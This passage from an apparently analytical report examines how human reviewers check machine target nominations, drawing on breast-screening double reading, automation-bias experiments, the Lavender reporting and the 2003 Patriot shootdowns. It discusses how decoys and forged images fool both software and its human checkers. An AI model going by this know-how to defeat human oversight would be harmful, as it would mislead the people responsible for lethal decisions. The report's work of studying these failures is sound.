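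Buser and colleagues cite research by Dixon and Wickens, including an experiment on controlling unmanned aircraft, in which people relied more on automation when they were busy. A reviewer with too many target nominations may therefore rely on the software's assessment long before getting tired. If so, a cap on nominations would be more useful during a busy first hour than at the end of a quiet shift.

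Caps on the number of nominations differ in how well they prevent rushing. A limit of 30 an hour allows an average of two minutes each, but a reviewer could approve 29 of them in ten seconds apiece and spend the rest of the hour on the last. That flexibility is useful if the reviewer can tell which nominations deserve more time, but dangerous if a good decoy looks like an easy case. A daily cap would do even less to prevent rushing, because a reviewer could reach it in the first hour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's suggestion of about 20 candidates per vetting session has the same weakness unless the session also has a minimum length.

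An army could test a cap on time or workload by randomly assigning shifts to different limits and planting test nominations in each shift. It would need about 290 independent test nominations under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. It would also have to count how often reviewers wrongly reject valid nominations.

### Twenty seconds per target

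Review times became a public issue in April 2024, when the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, and felt that a human reviewer added only a stamp of approval. By the officers' account, the main check was often whether the proposed target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

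The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

The officers were anonymous, and their accounts don't establish how common 20-second reviews were or how many mistakes a longer review would have caught. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, so a reviewer could approve dozens of people a day without breaking the airport limit. A rest break would not have lengthened the 20-second reviews the officers described.

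Twenty seconds is sometimes long enough. Airport screeners in the field study spent less than four seconds on the average bag, and half of the mammogram readings took 36 seconds or less. Those people had the relevant evidence in front of them and long practice in reading it. Membership of an armed group is not visible in the same way, and a reviewer may have to compare several records to judge it.

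What a reviewer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. If a reviewer only confirms that the target is a man, every man whom the program has wrongly marked will pass. Raising the minimum review time from 20 seconds to a minute would not catch these errors unless the reviewer also had to examine something else, such as who was using the phone that led the program to that person.

### Whether extra time improves the check

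Time pressure can change how people search as well as how long they look. Buser and colleagues cite a 2009 study by McCarley in which people who had to put speed ahead of accuracy switched to simpler search strategies. A reviewer in a hurry may likewise check the most obvious feature of a launcher and skip the ground around it.

More time can also make people less dependent on a machine's answer. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues had people predict students' performance with suggestions from a program that was sometimes wrong, and varied the time for each decision between 10 and 25 seconds. People with more time were more likely to move away from a wrong suggestion. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people extra time when the program was unsure and explained why, which helped them resist its mistakes in those cases.

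Such a schedule would save time in ordinary work, but an enemy could exploit it. The software may be very confident that a decoy is a real target, because the enemy built the decoy to look like one, so the most convincing deceptions would get the shortest reviews. An army that wanted to vary review times would do better to base them partly on how much harm a mistaken strike would do and on whether a second source supports the nomination.

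In the meal-planning experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one of the three designs for reducing overtrust made people wait for the program's suggestion. The main comparison pooled all three designs, so it doesn't show how much the wait contributed. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overtrust the most.

The timing of the delay probably matters. If the reviewer has to wait for the overlay, they can only look at the raw image in the meantime, which fits well with having them record their own verdict before they see the software's. If the software shows its answer first and then locks the approval button for a minute, the reviewer may spend that minute looking for reasons to agree.

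Extra time did not help in every task. People still tended to miss rare items when Wolfe's group forced them to respond more slowly, and the radiologists who spent about ten minutes on each forged CT scan still missed nearly every forgery. Added time can't reveal a fact that is in neither the image nor the file, so time alone seems most likely to help when one of them contains a clue that a hurried person would overlook.

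There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers would use a compulsory minute to look harder. The mammogram readers cut their average time by a quarter over 200 cases without finding a smaller share of cancers, so the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. A timer records only how long a file stays open. A reviewer who decided after ten seconds could answer messages for the other fifty, or open several files at once and approve them all when the minute was up.

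Requiring specific tasks would be harder to evade than a timer that only imposes a delay. The software could require the reviewer to open an earlier image of the same place and enter the date of the last independent sighting. Reviewers could still do these tasks carelessly, but a supervisor can check their answers against the file. A fair trial would give some reviewers the tasks, some a delay of the same length and some neither, then compare how often each group caught deception and wrongly rejected valid targets in test nominations. If the first two groups did equally well, the army could use the timer, which is simpler.

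## Second readers in breast screening and monitoring experiments

If extra time doesn't help one reviewer, an army could ask a second person to check the same nomination. Breast screening provides the largest record of how well a second check works. European programmes normally use double reading, in which two specialists each examine a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration.

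A recall resembles a rejected nomination, because in both cases the reviewer has seen something suspicious. A cancer that both readers miss resembles a decoy that two reviewers approve.

### What a second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of screening for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The records come from CO-OPS, the trial in which reversing the second reader's order made no difference. Only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers (8.9%), which added nearly 10% to the number the first readers found. Each extra cancer took about 1,280 extra readings to find.

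A second reader also flags some healthy women whom the first reader would have cleared. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women for more tests, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration cut the final figure to 4.08%, so double reading with arbitration recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, while finding more cancers.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that recalls rose instead in a southern Dutch region, from 3.0% to 3.6%, when a second reader checked the scans without seeing the first reader's verdict. Detection also rose, from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Arbitration is the most likely reason for the difference. An army that let either reviewer block a nomination should therefore expect to hold back more valid targets, while one that sent disagreements to a third person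 might reduce both kinds of error.

The English figures may slightly overstate the benefit of a second reader. The extra cancers that the second reader found tended to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have harmed the woman. This matters less for targeting, because a decoy that only the second reviewer spots would have drawn a strike like any other. The analysis also uses the first reader's decision as a stand-in for a lone reader's, but someone who knows that nobody else will look may read more carefully.

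### How often two people miss the same thing

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on correlated error. Suppose each reviewer misses a share $m$ of the false nominations, and score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. A reviewer's average score is then $m$, with variance $m(1-m)$. If $r$ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the covariance is $r\,m(1-m)$. The share that both miss is the product of the two averages plus the covariance:

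$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

Dividing by $m$ gives $m + r(1-m)$, the chance that a decoy that fooled the first reviewer also fools the second. The table uses the earlier example, in which each reviewer misses 30% of 20 false nominations.

| Correlation $r$ | Both miss | False nominations let through (of 20) | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
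| 0 | 9% | 1.8 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.9 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 23.7% | 4.7 | 79% |
| 1 | 30% | 6 | 100% |

Screening records give a rough idea of $r$ for real experts. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports on 382,490 English women whose second reader could not see the first reader's verdict. Of these women, 4,123 had cancer that was found at the screening or appeared within three years. First readers found 3,066 of these cancers, second readers found 3,226, and the full procedure found 3,355. About 19% were therefore missed by both readers or dismissed at arbitration. If the readers' errors had been independent, both would have missed only 6%. These numbers imply a correlation of about 0.7. A Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number of readers on screening outcome*, reports that a second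 reader raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.8.

Those estimates count a cancer as missed even if nobody could have seen it. Some interval cancers, which appear between two screenings, leave no trace on the earlier image. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even with hindsight, they found no sign of cancer in 82 of the cases (68.9%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases using a three-dimensional type of mammogram, the figure was 41%. Leaving out those shares of the English interval cancers would lower the correlation to about 0.5 or 0.6.

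The right correlation for target review depends on the decoy. If the decoy has a visible flaw that a tired or hurried person might overlook, around 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, and a second reviewer would catch about a third of what the first one missed. A decoy that looks exactly like a launcher from above is more like the cancers that left no trace, and the correlation for such decoys approaches 1.

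The same arithmetic shows how arbitration can help even when misses are correlated. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of false nominations and wrongly reject 5% of valid ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between them for both kinds of error.

| Verdicts | False nominations (of 20) | Valid nominations (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | about 12 | about 26 |
| They disagree | about 4 | about 47 |
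| Both approve | about 4 | about 908 |

An arbitrator who judged every dispute correctly would raise the number of decoys caught from 14 with one reviewer to 16, and cut the number of valid targets held back from 49 to 26. No real arbitrator is that accurate, but about one disputed nomination in 12 is false, compared with one in 50 overall, so rarity should be less of a problem for the arbitrator than for the first two reviewers. Arbitration can't help with the four decoys that both reviewers approved, because only disputed nominations go to the arbitrator.

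### Hiding the first reader's verdict

A second reader who can see the first reader's opinion may copy it. English screening centres differ on whether they let the second reader see it, and Cooper's team compared them using records of 1,119,191 women. For about a third of the women, the software showed the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

Second readers disagreed with a first reader's recall less often when they could see it (33.0% of cases) than when they couldn't (38.6%). Seeing that the first reader had cleared a woman made almost no difference. For such a woman at her first screening, the researchers' model estimated a 2.3% chance that the second reader would recall her either way.

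Cooper and colleagues conclude that second readers copy some of the first reader's recalls, so those cases never reach arbitration. After arbitration, 22.1% of the recalled women had cancer where the software hid the first reader's verdict, compared with 20.6% where it didn't. Hiding the verdict did not reliably change how many cancers the centres found. The counts also imply that the second reader alone found 8.6% of the detected cancers with the verdict hidden and 9.3% with it visible, so there is no sign that seeing a colleague's "clear" made second readers miss cancers.

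By contrast, an earlier Dutch study that Cooper's team cite found that the programme detected 83% of cancers when the first verdict was hidden and 76% when it was visible. That programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. Neither comparison was randomised. In England, first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their verdict, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways.

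An army could easily change its software to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, and the English evidence suggests that this would mainly prevent valid targets from being held back. It might raise the catch rate more in a hierarchy where a junior reviewer hesitates to contradict a senior one, but the screening studies did not test that. Both reviewers would also still see the software's opinion, and a wrong marker misled whole simulated teams in the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues.

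### Software in the second reader's place

Screening programmes are short of radiologists, so several have tried giving part of the second reader's work to software. The best test is MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Half of the women had standard double reading. For the other half, software gave each examination a risk rating from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of examinations rated 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The radiologists could see the rating from the start but were told to switch on the software's marks only after reading the images themselves.

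Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, after at least two years of follow-up.

| | Standard double reading | Software-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Healthy women recalled | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
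| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists therefore did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms. The effect on interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did.

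The improvement in the last row comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two large random groups should contain about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably have surfaced later or not at all. Earlier detection may benefit these women, but it has no clear counterpart in target review.

MASAI also removed the second reader from most examinations while giving the remaining reader the software's ratings and marks, so its results can't show what selective second reading would achieve by itself. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms in a Breast Cancer Screening Programme*, a Spanish comparison, suggests that poor selection can lose nearly all of the benefit of a second reader. Double reading for everyone found 148 cancers among 28,636 women, single reading found 137, and double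 reading only at a woman's first screening found 138.

An army that gives only some nominations a second review would need a good way to choose them. The recognition software's confidence is a poor basis for this choice, as it is for setting review times. A separate program that looks for signs of deception would be closer to the Swedish risk score, but an enemy could try to fool that too, as forged mammograms misled the diagnostic program in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Commanders could require a second review wherever a mistaken strike would do the most harm, and add a random sample of the rest so that no type of decoy reliably avoids a second review.

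In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a design that kept both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged examinations that looked clearly normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

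The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment 1,077 times, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate did not rise.

The radiologists made their judgments before seeing the alerts and still accepted about half of them. This is useful evidence for having target reviewers judge the raw image before they see any overlay. A similar alert for target review could appear only after the reviewer approved a nomination and show a reason for doubt, such as missing vehicle tracks. Nobody yet knows how many of the alerts the radiologists dismissed were correct.

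PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and several checks gave similar results. The "normal" tag also seems to have made radiologists look less closely. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with that tag and 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert. The quicker readings may just have been easier, but if software gave a deception a reassuring tag, reviewers would probably spend less time on it too.

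Software can help human readers because it misses different cancers than they do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of Google's system, found that the software flagged 25% of interval cancers. In a simulation, using it in place of the second reader cut reading time by 32%. But when the researchers tried the system at 12 working sites, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones. In target review, software has already made the first judgement, so a second program would help only if it failed on different decoys. Two programs trained on the same pictures of launchers may fail on the same decoys.

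### Less effort on a shared task

The calculations so far assume that people work as hard with a partner as they do alone. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, especially when nobody can tell who contributed what.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They gave 36 people, nearly all students, three simultaneous jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One job was to check an automatic controller by opening two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure, each time it reported on a reaction chamber. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this, while the others believed the person at the next workstation was checking the same reports and that only the team's result would count.

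People working alone fully checked 112.3 of the 144 reports on average, while those with a partner checked 84.6. Between them, two partners covered 125, which was not reliably more than one person alone. Two people working independently, each as diligently as the solo participants, would have covered about 137. Over the 48 minutes, solo participants began checking slightly more and partnered ones slightly less.

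Because the controller never made a mistake, that experiment measured effort and not detection. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. People who shared the task found 25% fewer of them than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were again no better than one person's. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs then had an advantage over one person.

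People in both experiments worked in parallel, whereas a second reviewer usually works after the first. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. People who received work from a nearly faultless first checker checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone.

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. About half worked alone. The others received pictures in which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, while those who saw the robot's marks found 3.3.

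Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board. The students who followed the robot also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suspect that these students looked without taking in what they saw. If so, a supervisor could not detect the problem from how long a reviewer spent or where they looked. The result needs repeating, because it rests on five defects per person and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. The marks may also have drawn attention away from the unmarked defects, as in the airport experiments, so loafing might not be the whole explanation.

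Loafing could cancel the benefit of a second target reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone has a catch rate of 70%, and sharing the job lowers that by a quarter, as it did in the 2018 experiments, to 52.5%. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, the pair would still catch 77%. At a correlation of 0.5, they would catch only 65%, less than one person working alone. The pair loses its advantage once the correlation passes about 0.3, and all the estimates from breast screening are higher.

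Second readers in English screening find extra cancers, so loafing evidently doesn't cancel out their contribution. One plausible reason is that the screening database stores each reader's own decision, so readers can expect that their individual misses could be seen. Armies could create the same expectation by injecting test targets. The 2018 experiments suggest that merely expecting individual feedback matters, so the tests might help even before there were enough of them to score anyone reliably.

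The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make American nuclear plants less secure. Many experts had wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan warned that a single cause could defeat every layer of protection (a common-mode error), that guards might shirk because they count on one another, and that people might overcompensate by taking more risks because they feel well protected. A commander who knows that two people check every nomination might, for example, tolerate less accurate software.

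Sagan also showed how shirking can make a large team less reliable than a small one. Suppose that one guard is 90% reliable and that each added guard lowers everyone's reliability by 15 percentage points. If their failures are independent, two guards are about 94% reliable, four are 91% reliable and five are 83% reliable. The result depends entirely on the assumed drop, so the example shows that adding guards can backfire but not that it usually does. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error.

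### Another person or another source

Deception is a common-mode error that an enemy causes deliberately. An inflatable launcher that looks real from above looks real to everyone who sees that picture. Radiologists who didn't suspect tampering accepted nearly every fake tumour in the forged CT scans, so a second or third opinion would have made almost no difference. In 2003, American Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy jet after the system showed a ballistic missile that wasn't there, and more people watching the same display would have seen the same false missile.

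A different source of evidence can be fairly weak and still catch more decoys than a second reviewer. At a correlation of 0.7, the second reviewer in the table misses 79% of the decoys that fooled the first. A source whose failures are unrelated to the first reviewer's would do better even if it exposed only 25% of them. At a correlation of 0.5, it would have to expose more than 35%.

Breast screening uses the same principle once a reader becomes suspicious. In the German programme, women whose mammograms still look doubtful after a group discussion go on to further tests, which may include ultrasound or MRI. But readers order these tests only when they suspect something, and a good decoy doesn't arouse suspicion. An army would therefore have to require a second source for every nomination where a mistake would do serious harm, rather than leave reviewers to request one.

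The second source could be another type of sensor, such as radar or an infrared camera, a record of radio signals, or an image the same camera took at another time. A launcher that hasn't moved in three weeks is suspicious, and so is one that appeared overnight without leaving tracks. An older picture also helps because the enemy may not have known anyone was taking it.

Real sources are never fully independent, though. A decoy with a heater inside can fool both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, and an enemy can add a transmitter or metal reflectors to fool radar. Each addition takes money and effort, so a second sensor may still reduce the number of convincing decoys. Reports can also look independent when they aren't. If two agencies both list a building as a command post because of the same old interview, their agreement adds nothing, and the reviewer would have to trace each report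 to its origin to discover this.

Requiring another source would also hold back valid targets. A real launcher may not transmit by radio, and cloud may block the only satellite that passes in time. Under American vetting rules, an agency abstains when it has no information about a target. A reviewer who treats that abstention as agreement gains no protection against deception. Recording "no information" separately from "confirmed" would at least let the commander see how many sources support the nomination. If there is only one, a second reviewer may still catch visible flaws. Preferably, that reviewer cannot see the first verdict and expects feedback on their own results.

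## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Neither shootdown involved enemy deception, but they are useful here because in both cases software reported a threat that wasn't there and people failed to stop the attack. Investigators in several inquiries later worked out what the crews had seen and what information they lacked.

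### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot crew works in a van and doesn't see the object it shoots at. The radar tracks the object, and a computer classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile, largely by how it flies. The computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system can also send a coded radio query, called IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the object may be hostile, or the transponder may be broken.

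John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and the Army at first told Patriot units not to use that mode. That changed after Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

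In 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged its missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken engagements are about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 2 of the 11 engagements by American batteries. When real threats are this rare, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the attacks wrong. These figures don't show what share of false tracks crews caught, because they leave out any that crews rejected.

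### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait before dawn and had just begun to descend. According to the British board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer an IFF query, and the crew fired in self-defence.

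The board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the event, but the difference matters because the crew might have had time to radio another unit in a minute and would not have in ten seconds.

Several other pieces of information could have contradicted the symbol.

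| Information | Why it did not help the crew |
|---|---|
| Reply to the encrypted IFF query | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning |
| Reply to an unencrypted query, which all coalition aircraft could answer | The battery had not loaded the codes, possibly because of its poor link to headquarters |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
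| The types of missile Iraq was likely to have | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world |
| The aircraft's next change of course | The crew fired before it happened |

The board thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them might not have helped. A power failure could have stopped the Tornado from sending either kind of reply, and there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during its mission.

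The crew had followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, an American military news release from 2004, reports that US investigators reached the same conclusion. The training was part of the problem because it taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, but people who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait.

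### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired, according to Hawley. The computers could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking, but they couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq, back to their aircraft carrier. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. On its final approach, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for the ballistic missile but found one of the jets instead. It shot down the jet and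 killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a different account, which Thomas Ricks reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also saw a missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

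Hawley's account explains more than Central Command's summary, which did not say how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's team also read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. Still, the two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, and the public evidence doesn't fully settle the question.

Neither account gives the time the operators had to decide. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes Army guidance from 2002 that warned of very limited time for decisions about ballistic missiles. Other radars, on aircraft and ships, might have shown that there was no missile, but the Defense Science Board found that the American forces lacked the communication links and the means of matching tracks needed to combine data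 from different sensors. A working transponder might not have saved the jet either, if Hawley is right that the track came from interference rather than the jet.

### Why the second look did not help

The standby rule used a launcher setting as an approval step. The tactical director seems to have expected to make another decision after the launchers were ready, but automatic mode required none. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A separate control for consenting to fire would have prevented this misunderstanding.

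An extra approval might not have prevented the shootdown. Standby delayed the launch but gave the director no new evidence about the track. If Central Command's account is right, the people in charge did decide to fire, because they all believed the false track was a missile. In that case, another approver would have looked at the same false track.

The second battery's report made things worse by looking like independent confirmation. Suppose the director at first considers a real missile and a false track equally likely, and a real missile would certainly appear on both radars. If a false track has a 1% chance of also appearing on the second radar, the second report should raise the probability of a real missile from 50% to 99%. If whatever caused the false track would also produce it on the second radar, the probability should stay at 50%. Correlated errors between second readers cause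 the same problem, but the director has much less time to notice it.

Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so they had one more chance to stop the attack. An Army board thought the evidence by then was good enough to justify aborting, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

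The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. The batteries launched no more missiles, mistakenly or otherwise. Hawley says the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot had to defend. The rule's apparent success is therefore weak evidence of how well the controllers could tell real missiles from false ones.

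### The remedies and what became of them

The inquiries broadly agreed on what to fix, and much of it was already known. The Defense Science Board said that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), transponders had become overloaded with queries in earlier tests. The Defense Science Board wanted the system repaired and safe corridors set up for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of the RAF's Strike Command also asked for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

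The Army tested a new battalion-level coordination centre, modelled on the command rooms of Navy cruisers, to give crews a wider picture. By 2017 it had also added more oversight to Patriot's chain of command.

Weapon Safe, a control Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), was the change that most directly addressed the second shootdown. Operators have to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, and they no longer need to put launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. This fixes the ambiguity in the director's order but doesn't help the operator determine whether the track is real.

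Training was harder to change. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises they hadn't been briefed on. Hawley's team built a demonstration course in which experienced operators coached crews through deliberate practice. Units could later buy the extra simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

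Training had improved by 2017, with trainees practising on incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the computer's classification. But courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

In a 2006 trial of software meant to correct the problems of 2003, Hawley's team saw mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often. Hawley reported in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned the Army about automation since 1992 and helped design the proposed training. But J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, also concluded after a later trial that Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

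Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks. According to Hawley, its developers assumed that operators would make up for these errors, and nobody tested the assumption. A realistic test would need many harmless tracks as well as threats. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said in 2005 that evaluating a whole battalion required simulators that load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

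### The Navy's approach

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air defence system for ships. Both can identify tracks and fire automatically, or leave those steps to people. Automatic engagement was Patriot's default in the Army's 2002 guidance, whereas the Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and teaches them that parts of the system may fail.

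This comparison makes a good case that training and rules affect how far people trust a machine, but it can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a few disasters and gives no error rates. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, apparently failed to take in the system's correct identification of an airliner and shot it down. A 1991 Navy manual quoted in the paper warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but says that if time is short, crews must assume that a contact that doesn't reply correctly is an enemy. Sailors who followed that instruction might well have fired on the Tornado too.

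In December 2024, a month after the Georgetown paper appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy's inquiry, described in *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), found that the IFF system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. People on the cruiser believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. They marked the two jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for enemy missiles.

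According to Janes, the Navy also cited a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser as a cause, which suggests that a more assertive colleague might have stopped the captain. But that colleague would have needed a reason to doubt the track, and the two systems most likely to provide one were unreliable. Having more people in the room did not solve the problem that the Patriot crews had faced 21 years earlier.

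### From accident to deception

A false track looks the same on the screen whether interference, a broken transponder or an enemy produced it. In each case, the crew has to find information other than the icon that contradicts the track. The shootdowns are therefore good evidence of how an approval step can fail against deception, even though nobody was trying to deceive the crews.

The shootdowns are weaker evidence about which safeguards would work against deliberate deception, because those that would have helped in 2003 may help less against a capable opponent. Waiting would probably have exposed the error over Kuwait, because the Tornado was about to change course, but an enemy who creates a false track will try to keep it convincing for longer. The missing communications equipment in 2003 was bad luck, but an enemy could jam the radio link so that a crew can't ask anyone else.

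Patriot crews were also under unusual pressure to fire, because they could die within a minute if they wrongly rejected a real missile. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a planned target usually loses only an opportunity to strike. Target reviewers face the most similar pressure when a fleeting target seems about to attack friendly troops. With planned targets, they have time to check with a different kind of sensor, which the battalion could not do. An approval screen could show which sensor produced each report, so that reviewers don't mistake two reports with the same origin for separate sightings.

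## American strike review from Kabul in 2021 to the Maven changes of 2026

The American strike cell that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched its target for about eight hours, whereas the Patriot crews had a minute at most to discover that a track was false. The extra time did not help, and the inquiry that followed led to a safeguard aimed at the reviewers' own beliefs.

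### Eight hours of video in Kabul

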